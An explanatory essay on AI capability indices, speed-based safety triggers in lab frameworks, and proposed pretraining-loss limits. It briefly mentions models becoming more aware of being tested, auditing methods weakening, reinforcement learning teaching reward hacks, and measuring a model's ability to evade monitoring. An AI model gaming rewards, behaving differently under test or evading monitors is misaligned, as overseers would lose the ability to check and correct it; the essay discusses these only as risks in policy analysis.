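The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks and publishes the code. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind funded the work. The method resembles item response theory, the statistics behind many school and IQ tests. Examiners use that theory to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time, which lets them compare pupils who took different tests.

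In the index, each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The benchmark's steepness sets how fast scores climb as models pass that point. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that steepness depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, the benchmark detects small differences between models near that level and none elsewhere. If their difficulty varies a lot, the benchmark covers a wider range, but it has few questions at each level and its results are noisier.

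Suppose three models have taken one or both of two tests:

| | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Model Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Model Z | not tested | 88% | 3 |

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so we can set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. X scored 73% on that test, which is σ(1), so its ability is 1. Y scored 88%, which is σ(2), so its ability is 2. Y scored 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. X's ability is one unit below that difficulty and it scored 12%, which is σ(−2), so the hard test's steepness is 2. Z scored 88% on the hard test, so 2(C − 2) = 2 and its ability, C, is 3. Z never took the easy test, but its predicted score there is σ(3), or 95%.

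Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the numbers that fit best. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on their scale. Epoch AI has since rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, which makes the yearly gain roughly 13 points. A score means little until someone converts it back into test results. For example, GPT-5 mini scored about 142 in one of Epoch AI's datasets, and it got 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

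### What a continuous scale offers

Epoch's index can remain usable after models saturate one of its benchmarks, because Epoch can add a harder one and keep older models on the same scale. But saturation can still recur. When Anthropic built its own version of the index, it found that most of the benchmarks in it were too easy for Anthropic's newest model, which made that model's score much less certain.

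A continuous scale also lets a company estimate when models will reach a limit. If the limit is 170 and the best models are at 162 and gaining 14 points a year, the company has about seven months before they reach it. The company can also tie its precautions to the scale in small steps, such as somewhat better security every few points, so that a developer gains little by stopping at 169.

A trigger based on the speed of progress can work without anyone knowing which score is dangerous, as long as the parties agree on what normal progress looks like. But a trigger that responds only to acceleration would not fire during steady progress, even if models became much stronger. At 14 points a year, models would gain 42 points in three years, which is more than the distance on the public index from the original GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

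Training loss is also continuous, but it misses whatever a model learns in the later reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

### Commitments about speed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a speed-based threshold for AI self-improvement. If a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt development until it had defined adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research-scientist agent, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, or if it meets a lagging indicator based on speed. To meet the lagging indicator, the model must bring about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (OpenAI gives four weeks as an example), and keep this up "sustainably for several months".

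Anthropic's threshold also has two parts. As Anthropic described it in July 2026, its models meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also meet it if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration" that probably comes from automating the research. In April, the company had described the second part as, roughly, "compressing two years of AI R&D progress into one".

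Critics say these triggers fire too late, and OpenAI's is more open to that criticism. On the public index, the step from o1 to o3 was 4.4 points. One such step every four weeks for six months would add about 29 points, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The trigger would fire only after that gain. The leading indicator would give little early warning, since it requires a model that already outperforms the best human researchers. OpenAI also doesn't define a generational improvement, so people could reasonably disagree about whether one had occurred.

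Anthropic's factor of two is much lower, and the company intends it to trigger early in any feedback loop. But it has a different timing problem, as Anthropic points out, because a new model's score reflects the help its developers had from *earlier* models. If that help doubled the pace of progress, the model that provided it will already have been in use for months by the time the trend changes.

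### How long before anyone notices?

Any trend needs a few results before a change stands out from chance. Suppose that a company's models have gained 13.6 points a year, with individual models scattered around the line by a standard deviation of 2 points. Progress then doubles. The new models pull away from the old line at an extra 13.6 points a year, so they are 4 points (two standard deviations) above it after 4 / 13.6 of a year, or about 3.5 months. More generally, if progress becomes k times as fast, the wait in months is

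12 × 4 / (13.6 × (k − 1))

| New pace | Wait until models are 4 points above the old line | Points gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.1 months | 12 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | 8 |
| 3 times | 1.8 months | 6 |
| 5 times | 0.9 months | 5 |

A fivefold acceleration would therefore show within a month, so OpenAI's "several months" aren't needed to distinguish it from ordinary scatter. The longer wait does guard against mistaking a single unusually good model for a lasting change, which is a reasonable worry, but at five times the normal speed, a great deal of progress would happen during the wait.

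These waits are also optimistic, because they assume that the company has a new model to test on the right day and knows the old line exactly. Even if progress hasn't changed, one model in 44 will land at least two standard deviations above the line by luck. A company that tests ten models a year would therefore have about a one-in-five chance of a false alarm each year.

Ho and colleagues ran a fuller test on simulated data. They simulated models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled, fitted a line with one bend in it, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was steep enough compared with the first. With moderate noise, they detected the acceleration within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the same procedure gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

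With a false-alarm rate that high, an alarm is weak evidence. If you thought beforehand that there was a one-in-ten chance that progress had doubled, and the procedure never missed a real doubling, an alarm would raise your estimate only to 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the procedure to decide what to investigate, which is sensible but far less drastic than halting development.

In the real data, the best fit had a bend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, so a rule that required the slope to double would have narrowly failed to trigger.

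### What Anthropic saw in 2026

Anthropic introduced its index, the AECI, in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match the public ones. To look for acceleration, Anthropic takes only the models that advanced its frontier, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

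Anthropic's estimate of how much progress sped up with Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where it placed the bend in the trend. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the bend at Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on one new model, which came out two months after the previous one. If Anthropic had waited another two months to announce the same model, that slope would have been about half as steep. A company could exploit this by delaying an announcement, so a speed-based rule should use the date a model was ready rather than its release date.

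Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In that model's system card it fitted a single line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year, and compared later models with it:

| Model | Position against the earlier line |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 5.8 points above, about five months ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April) | 1.0 point above, within the usual error |
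| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | on the line |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | above |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | above |

If we keep the assumed scatter of 2 points, a rule triggered by any model 4 points above the trend line would have triggered in April. A rule that required two models in a row above the trend line would not have triggered until July, because the two Opus models interrupted the run.

Nine days is far too short for Opus 4.7 to show that Mythos Preview was a fluke or that it wasn't speeding up Anthropic's research. Opus 4.7 also belongs to a less capable class of model than Mythos, so Anthropic didn't use it to calculate the slopes.

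The July result shows that calculating the slope still involves considerable discretion. Opus 5 scored 162.1, nominally the highest AECI so far, against 161.3 for Mythos 5. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Opus 5 hadn't advanced the frontier and left it out of the slope calculation. That is defensible, since the 95% interval for Opus 5 ran from 158.0 to 167.3 and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. But a commitment that depended on the slope would need a rule for such cases before the score was known.

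### Was AI the cause?

A company's progress can speed up because it hired more people or bought more chips. Anthropic's threshold therefore counts only the part of an acceleration that comes from AI, and in April the company gave four reasons for thinking that the threshold hadn't been reached:

- Interviews with the staff involved indicated that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI.
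- The slope reflected the contribution of earlier models, not that of Mythos Preview.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but computing power also limits research. Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times that productivity gain to double overall progress.
- Staff had credited the model with several major research contributions, which turned out on inspection to be smaller or different in kind.

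The first reason is the most direct, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was also the one it could least substantiate in public. The second shows only that the slope was the wrong evidence about this particular model, so AI may still have played a part.

Six months later, METR found that progress on the AECI had been nearly twice as fast since October 2025, and tentatively credited AI with most of the current acceleration. It also reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. If the faster pace began in October 2025, the first public sign came after six months and the outside estimate after 13 months, compared with 3.5 months in the worked example.

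The public index hardly shows the change. Epoch AI fits one straight line of 14 points a year to the best models from any company since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Part of Anthropic's jump may have been catching up with other companies. Its Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 on the public index when it was released in November 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was already at 153.1. A trigger for one company and a trigger for the whole industry could therefore produce different results in the same month.

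The same public data show a clear acceleration with reasoning models, which came from a new training method that people developed, not from automated research. Models without the reasoning technique had advanced by only 6 points a year. A rule that triggered when progress doubled would have triggered for reasoning models.

Google DeepMind reported something similar in October 2026, according to Decrypt. The company said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, although AI now wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Both companies therefore had a model above their trend line and attributed it mainly to something other than AI, on evidence that outsiders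 mostly can't examine.

Then, in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may be compatible, since AI could be doing a growing share of the work while the remaining problems get harder, which would leave the slope unchanged.

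That possibility weakens one common use of these indices. Anthropic argues that if it sees no overall acceleration, it can be reasonably sure that AI is not speeding up progress. This holds only if everything else stays the same. If hiring slowed, or each further gain took more effort, AI could make up the difference and the line would stay straight. The slope would rise only later, when AI was already doing much of the research.

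Companies could measure AI's share of their research directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that labs report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. These figures are easier to connect to a cause than a change in an index's trend, but outsiders can't check them on their own.

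### Does the scale have equal units?

Progress can be called "twice as fast" only if every point on the scale represents an equal step. Celsius has this property, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability does, so an apparent acceleration may be an artifact of the scale.

His first objection is to the S-shaped curve in the formula. In the worked example, the curve counted a rise from 50% to 73% as one unit of ability, and a rise from 73% to 88% as another. The scores don't require this, since Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the data just as well. On a straight line, the first rise represents about one and a half times as much ability as the second.

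Lewis accepts that this problem is fairly minor for the broad picture. A ranking of the models that ignores the distances between them has a correlation of about 0.97 with the ECI. But a trigger based on slopes depends on those distances.

He considers the second objection more serious. The index uses different tests for recent models than for older ones. From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models released that year. Lewis calculated that the newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. The method can separate faster progress from steeper benchmarks only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shape, stretched or shifted. If they don't, some of the 2024 acceleration could be an artefact of the newer benchmarks.

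Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, which seems to confirm the change in trend. Lewis doubts that this is independent evidence, because METR also combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and models were moving from the first set to the second at about that time.

Epoch AI takes the opposite view. It describes the ECI as linear, and says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, and that a change in slope means faster or slower progress. It also checked the 2024 change in slope against other measures, and found that progress sped up on a group of mathematics benchmarks and on time horizons, but not on the WeirdML benchmark.

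WeirdML fits Lewis's explanation, since a single unchanging test has no switch between benchmarks that could produce a bend. The other results fit both views. Lewis concedes that his analysis is far from conclusive, because benchmarks might have become steeper while the index correctly allowed for it. Reasoning models were also a real advance in how companies train AI, so some acceleration in 2024 would be unsurprising.

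The Mythos Preview jump is harder to dismiss. Nine days later, Anthropic placed Opus 4.7 on the same index, 4.8 points lower relative to the same trend line. A change in the tests over time can't account for a gap between two models from the same month, though a set of benchmarks that happened to suit Mythos could exaggerate it. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks. When Anthropic varied the data and the method, the trend still bent upwards, but the size of the bend changed considerably.

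A commitment can use an imperfect measure of progress as long as it names the measure, but it has to choose carefully, because the same progress can be steady on one scale and accelerating on another. Epoch found that 5 points on its index corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, steady progress of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or a sevenfold increase in the time horizon. The speed is constant when measured in points, but it doubles about every four months when measured in hours of horizon gained per year. A rule that fired whenever progress became "twice as fast" would therefore never fire if it used index points, but would fire about three times a year if it used hours, for the same models.

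Developers could also reduce the second problem by calculating the slopes before and after a suspected bend from one fixed set of benchmarks, on which all the models were tested. Lewis expects that using fewer benchmarks would add so much noise that a real change could disappear too. Ho and colleagues' simulations support this concern, since an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long.

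### Equal scores, unequal work

Even a perfect scale would reduce many skills to one number. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index, but when Kelly Hong tested six models on Epoch's own work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

The work exposed weaknesses that may not lower a model's score on the benchmarks in an index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. They did better on some narrower jobs, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

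Ho and colleagues had already found that models from different developers have different strengths. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on a test of interpreting images. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, and a commitment about hacking should use the hacking index. There is no equivalent for research judgment, because few automatically scored tests measure it.

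A general index can miss gains in research ability, as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 shows. The model scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the AECI, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the score is too low because Anthropic didn't give a model meant for internal work a full range of general skills. On CoBench, the company's internal test of real research problems, Model 2 covered more than a third of the distance between Mythos 5's score and the score Anthropic would expect of a system able to replace its technical staff.

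## Could developers share a limit based on training loss?

Developers could share a limit based on training loss, but they would have to measure loss the same way and also limit what finished models can do. The second limit is needed because loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the stage that produced many of the recent gains in ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits of this kind on 22 November 2026, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December.

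### What loss measures

A developer builds a language model in two main stages. The first is pretraining, which produces a base model by training it to predict each token in an enormous collection of text from the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Pretraining loss measures only the base model.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

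loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the total, while one given 1% adds 4.6, so a lower loss is better. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 0.69 the perplexity is 2, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

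A good predictor is also a good compressor, because the tokens it expects can be stored in very few bits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a modern AI system's intelligence comes from prediction and compression, and that other techniques mainly harness it. For example, working out what a program is for helps a model predict the program's next line.

Loss has no top score like a benchmark's 100%, but it can't fall to zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable. Nobody knows what the lowest possible loss is. Until models get near it, loss can keep distinguishing between them without harder questions, an answer key or experts timed on tasks. Measuring loss also requires no scaffold or token budget, and a developer can do it before reinforcement learning starts, which may be months before there is a finished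 model to test.

But a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct predictions. Suppose one model is 99.9% sure of each of its answers to ten yes-or-no questions and gets nine right. Its one confident mistake raises its average loss to 0.69. A second model is only 60% sure of each answer and gets eight right, and its loss is 0.59. The less accurate model therefore has the lower loss and the lower perplexity, which is the kind of case that *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses mathematically. A more confident model gets a better score only if it is also sufficiently more accurate.

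### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Once developers reached the first milestone, they could move to a second limit with a new milestone.

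This is an if-then commitment with a loss figure as the trigger, but Pachocki didn't say what the figure should be. The closest he came was a forecast, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and he warns that current tests may not cover them. He also expects models to become more aware of being tested and the main methods of auditing them to get worse. According to Davidmanheim, several of Pachocki's colleagues soon said that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal.

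Loss has an advantage over training compute, the measure that legislators chose. As training methods improve, developers can train more capable models within the same compute limit. Better methods also lower the loss, so a loss limit would account for them, whether people or AI systems had invented them.

Choosing the number is harder. A loss of 0.70 means that the model gives the right token a typical probability of 50%, compared with 47% at 0.76, but a regulator can't tell from those figures what the model can do. OpenAI has a few past reference points. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). But people matched these abilities to losses after the fact. The 0.68 to 0.70 range is an extrapolation, so its upper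 end is not a known danger line.

### How fast is loss falling?

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, leaving out a further, unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR later widened its estimate of the speed-up to between four and ten times, depending on how it fitted the trend.

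Any deadline depends heavily on which slope is used. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate and about two years and nine months at the old one. The shorter estimate is a sound basis for planning only if the recent rate is real and will last.

It could be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the graph. There are at least two ways it might contribute:

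- The test text is code, and developers now train their models on more code. Loss on code could therefore fall faster than loss on text in general.
- OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published figures don't correct for this, the two models' losses aren't comparable.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence against the first. He measured 19 models with public weights on code, web pages and a mixture of other text. Models that did well on one collection generally did well on the others, and the main results hardly depended on the choice of collection. But OpenAI's training data may have shifted towards code more than these models' did, and only OpenAI can check that.

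The new tokenizer can't explain much of the change in 2026, because OpenAI adopted it two years earlier. But it could have made the earlier trend look too flat, because it has a larger vocabulary and tends to divide a text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse against GPT-4 than it was, and the later acceleration would look a little sharper.

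The acceleration may also be real but temporary. LessWrong user gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this view, the acceleration came from OpenAI fixing its pretraining problems, applying a backlog of ordinary human research, and using computing power it already had.

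Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the 0.76 model in 2026, loss fell by about 0.15, or 0.04 to 0.05 a year. If that longer average is the better guide, models would need another 14 to 18 months to go from 0.76 to 0.70. The backlog explanation fits the flat stretch before 2026 well, but a company that had just automated part of its research might produce the same graph. Because a backlog runs out, a few more models should help to distinguish the two explanations.

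Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index changes trend when OpenAI's loss does. Techkoll reports a possible explanation, which three METR researchers published on 5 December as a lightly reviewed note. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from larger gains from writing before answering until late 2025, and more from better next-token prediction in 2026, while overall capability rose steadily.

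If that is right, a loss trigger and an index trigger would have given very different warnings about the same company. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so a loss trigger would have registered almost none of the progress in between.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he finds three faults with it as the basis for a limit.

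The first is that loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures he gives for four OpenAI models, with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of benchmark results:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

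The losses of GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002, but their index scores are 22 points apart, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

If developers had agreed on a training-loss limit of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have crossed it and o3 would not have, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. A high loss is therefore poor evidence that a finished model is safe.

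The jump from GPT-4o to o3 came when reasoning models were new, and it might have been a one-off. Ivanov's study suggests otherwise. All 19 of his models are reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the public index from the loss of its base model and its release date:

index score = a − b × loss + 6.9 × years

The last term measures progress not reflected in loss. If two models had the same loss but were released a year apart, the later one would typically score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so 52% of that pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) would continue even if loss stopped falling. A limit on loss could then at most halve the speed of progress.

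"At most" matters because developers who couldn't improve their base models would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, which may respond differently to reinforcement learning. Still, the result is a useful middle position between the o3 example, where loss captured almost nothing, and the idea that a limit on loss alone could control the pace.

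Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the loss without changing what the model can do, by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. The third is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress because, for example, it can teach a model reward hacks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to develop better training methods.

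The third objection is more serious than the first, because a limit that misses half of progress is still useful, while one that shifts work to a riskier kind of training could leave people worse off. Developers can address this by also limiting the finished models' abilities, so that a company can't gain by moving its effort from one stage of training to the other.

Kaplan proposes a set of measures instead of a single one, and oaoage lists three things they should cover:

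- the model's overall capability
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers. The two companies are closer than Faisal (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, which sums up the reply as "the brake would not work". Pachocki had already written "and other measurements", and Kaplan described the drawbacks as problems a complete system would need to mitigate. The companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give training loss. Neither company has published a number at which a developer would have to stop.

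### Why losses from different companies don't compare

Each company has its own tokenizer. One might treat "unbelievable" as a single token, while another might split it into three. The last of the three is easy to predict from "un" and "believ", so shorter tokens tend to produce a lower average loss. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of undated course notes, warns that a developer can reduce perplexity just by changing the size of its vocabulary.

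Suppose that two models read the same text of 1,000 bytes, which is about 1,000 characters of plain English:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.200 |
| Model B | 320 | 0.65 | 208 | 0.208 |

Model B has a much lower loss per token, but it predicts the text slightly worse. Model B would cross a limit of 0.70 per token, but model A, the better predictor, would not.

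The example resembles the real situation. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to the limit than equally good ones from OpenAI. He accepts that the rule could allow for this, but objects that others shouldn't have to explain why a proposed common rule needs adjusting to be fair.

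The adjustment itself is easy, because every model reads the same number of bytes:

loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / number of bytes

A loss limit of 0.70 per token would be 0.175 per byte for model A and 0.224 per byte for model B. The developers could agree on one limit per byte, and each could convert it to a limit per token for its own model.

Loss per byte gives companies a shared unit, but they also need to use the same text, since computer code is usually more predictable than a novel, and one company's code may be more predictable than another's. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own test data, so the heights of their two curves don't show which company is ahead, though readers can compare the curves' shapes. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's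 had kept falling before then while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble a shared test text fairly easily. The text would have to be newer than every model's training data, as Ivanov's was, or a model might have memorised it. The testers would also need to give each model the same amount of preceding text, because models usually predict better with more context. When they replaced an old text with a newer one, they would have to test some of the same models on both. Otherwise a change of text could look like a change in ability, especially if AI systems had written much of the new text in a style that models predict easily.

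### Could a developer raise its loss on purpose?

A limit would give developers a reason to report a higher loss. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, give an extreme example in which a company builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite.

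Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler versions might be hard even to classify. A company could train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words in the middle of a passage. It could also add training data that worsens the model's predictions on the test text. All of these could have legitimate purposes. Larsen and colleagues would therefore want skilled auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to see whether it recovers an ability the company has hidden.

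In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it is surely easy to raise perplexity while doing only trivial harm to the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most plausible alternatives would be easier to game. Both could be right. A developer can easily lower its benchmark score by testing its model half-heartedly, which leaves the model intact. To raise a base model's loss, the developer must either damage the model or tamper with the measurement, and an auditor with enough access has a reasonable chance of catching that. Without such access, loss is no safer than a benchmark score, because nobody outside the company can rerun the test.

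### Progress that builds up behind the limit

Larsen and colleagues examine a simple version of the proposal, in which developers agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI development. Their main reservation is that companies would keep discovering better training methods, and the limit would only stop them from using those methods fully.

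The unused methods could leak to a rival that hadn't agreed to the limit. They would also let a company catch up quickly if it broke the agreement or the limit was loosened. At the 2026 rate, the improvements saved up over a year of waiting could lower loss by as much as 0.156. A company that had them all ready could go from 0.70 to about 0.54 in a single training run. That is a problem for Pachocki's plan of successive limits, because one run could cross several of them without anyone having seen the models in between.

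Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI has some version of this problem. Pachocki's proposal would let work on later training continue, so it would leave slightly less progress unused than a limit on all abilities. But they think it's plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably then build even smarter systems despite the limit.

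They support the proposal anyway, as long as a reasonable third party applies it. A temporary delay is harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Some limits might also last, or rise only gradually. They expect that developers could add limits on later training once a first standard existed. They would favour the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

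Their argument is convincing if the developers use the delay well. A year's delay could easily be worth a burst of progress afterwards if researchers used it to build a reliable replacement for today's monitors, but otherwise developers would end the year with the same weak monitoring and much better training methods. The milestone matters as much as the limit, and Pachocki gives only an example of one. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If no one does, companies would face growing pressure to abandon the limit before meeting its condition.

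### What can outsiders check?

Anyone with enough computing power can measure a model's loss if its developer has released the base model. Ivanov did this and published the code, though he couldn't publish the test texts because of copyright. He had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models, because it didn't fit on his machine.

For the leading closed models, outsiders have only the figures companies choose to publish. They can refit OpenAI's 13 losses, as METR did, but they can't remeasure them without the base models and the private code OpenAI tested them on. Customers can't reconstruct the figures from the finished products, because reinforcement learning changes the probability a model gives each token. The same applies to Anthropic's curve.

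Pachocki acknowledges that publishing even this much gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Companies could limit this exposure by sharing their training losses only with each other or with an auditor, but the public would then have to trust whoever saw them.

A tester wouldn't need a copy of the model to check a reported loss. The company could register a fingerprint of the finished base model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The tester could then supply a text written after the registration and, with supervised access to the probabilities the model gave each token, calculate the loss per byte. The tester would also have to confirm that the company's product was built from that base model, since a company near the limit could register a weaker one.

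## How early must a trigger fire, and who declares it?

A trigger has to fire early enough for a developer to finish its safeguards before models become dangerous. The developer usually decides whether its own trigger has fired. In November 2026, informed people disagreed about whether one of Anthropic's triggers had fired.

For a measure that grows exponentially, such as the time horizon, the rule for setting the level is

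trigger level = danger level × 2^(−lead time / doubling time)

To find where its trigger belongs, a company can halve the danger level once for each doubling that will happen while it prepares. The number of doublings is the lead time divided by the doubling time. Suppose a company thinks that a 50% horizon of 160 hours would be dangerous, and it needs six months to prepare. Its trigger belongs at about 50 hours if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 88 hours if they double every seven months.

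The lead time also has to cover testing and publication. METR published its estimate for Gemini 3 Pro 11 weeks after launch, and a delay that long would extend a six-month lead time to about eight and a half months.

| Lead time | Trigger if horizons double every 3.6 months | Trigger if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50 hours | 88 hours |
| 8.5 months | 31 hours | 69 hours |
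| 12 months | 16 hours | 49 hours |
| 24 months | 1.6 hours | 15 hours |

Underestimating how fast task horizons grow is worse for a company than overestimating it. If the company assumes that horizons double every seven months and sets its trigger at 88 hours, but they actually double every 3.6 months, it gets about three months to prepare instead of six. If it assumes 3.6 months and the actual doubling time is seven, it gets almost a year. Unless the response is very burdensome, the company should therefore assume the fastest pace that the evidence supports.

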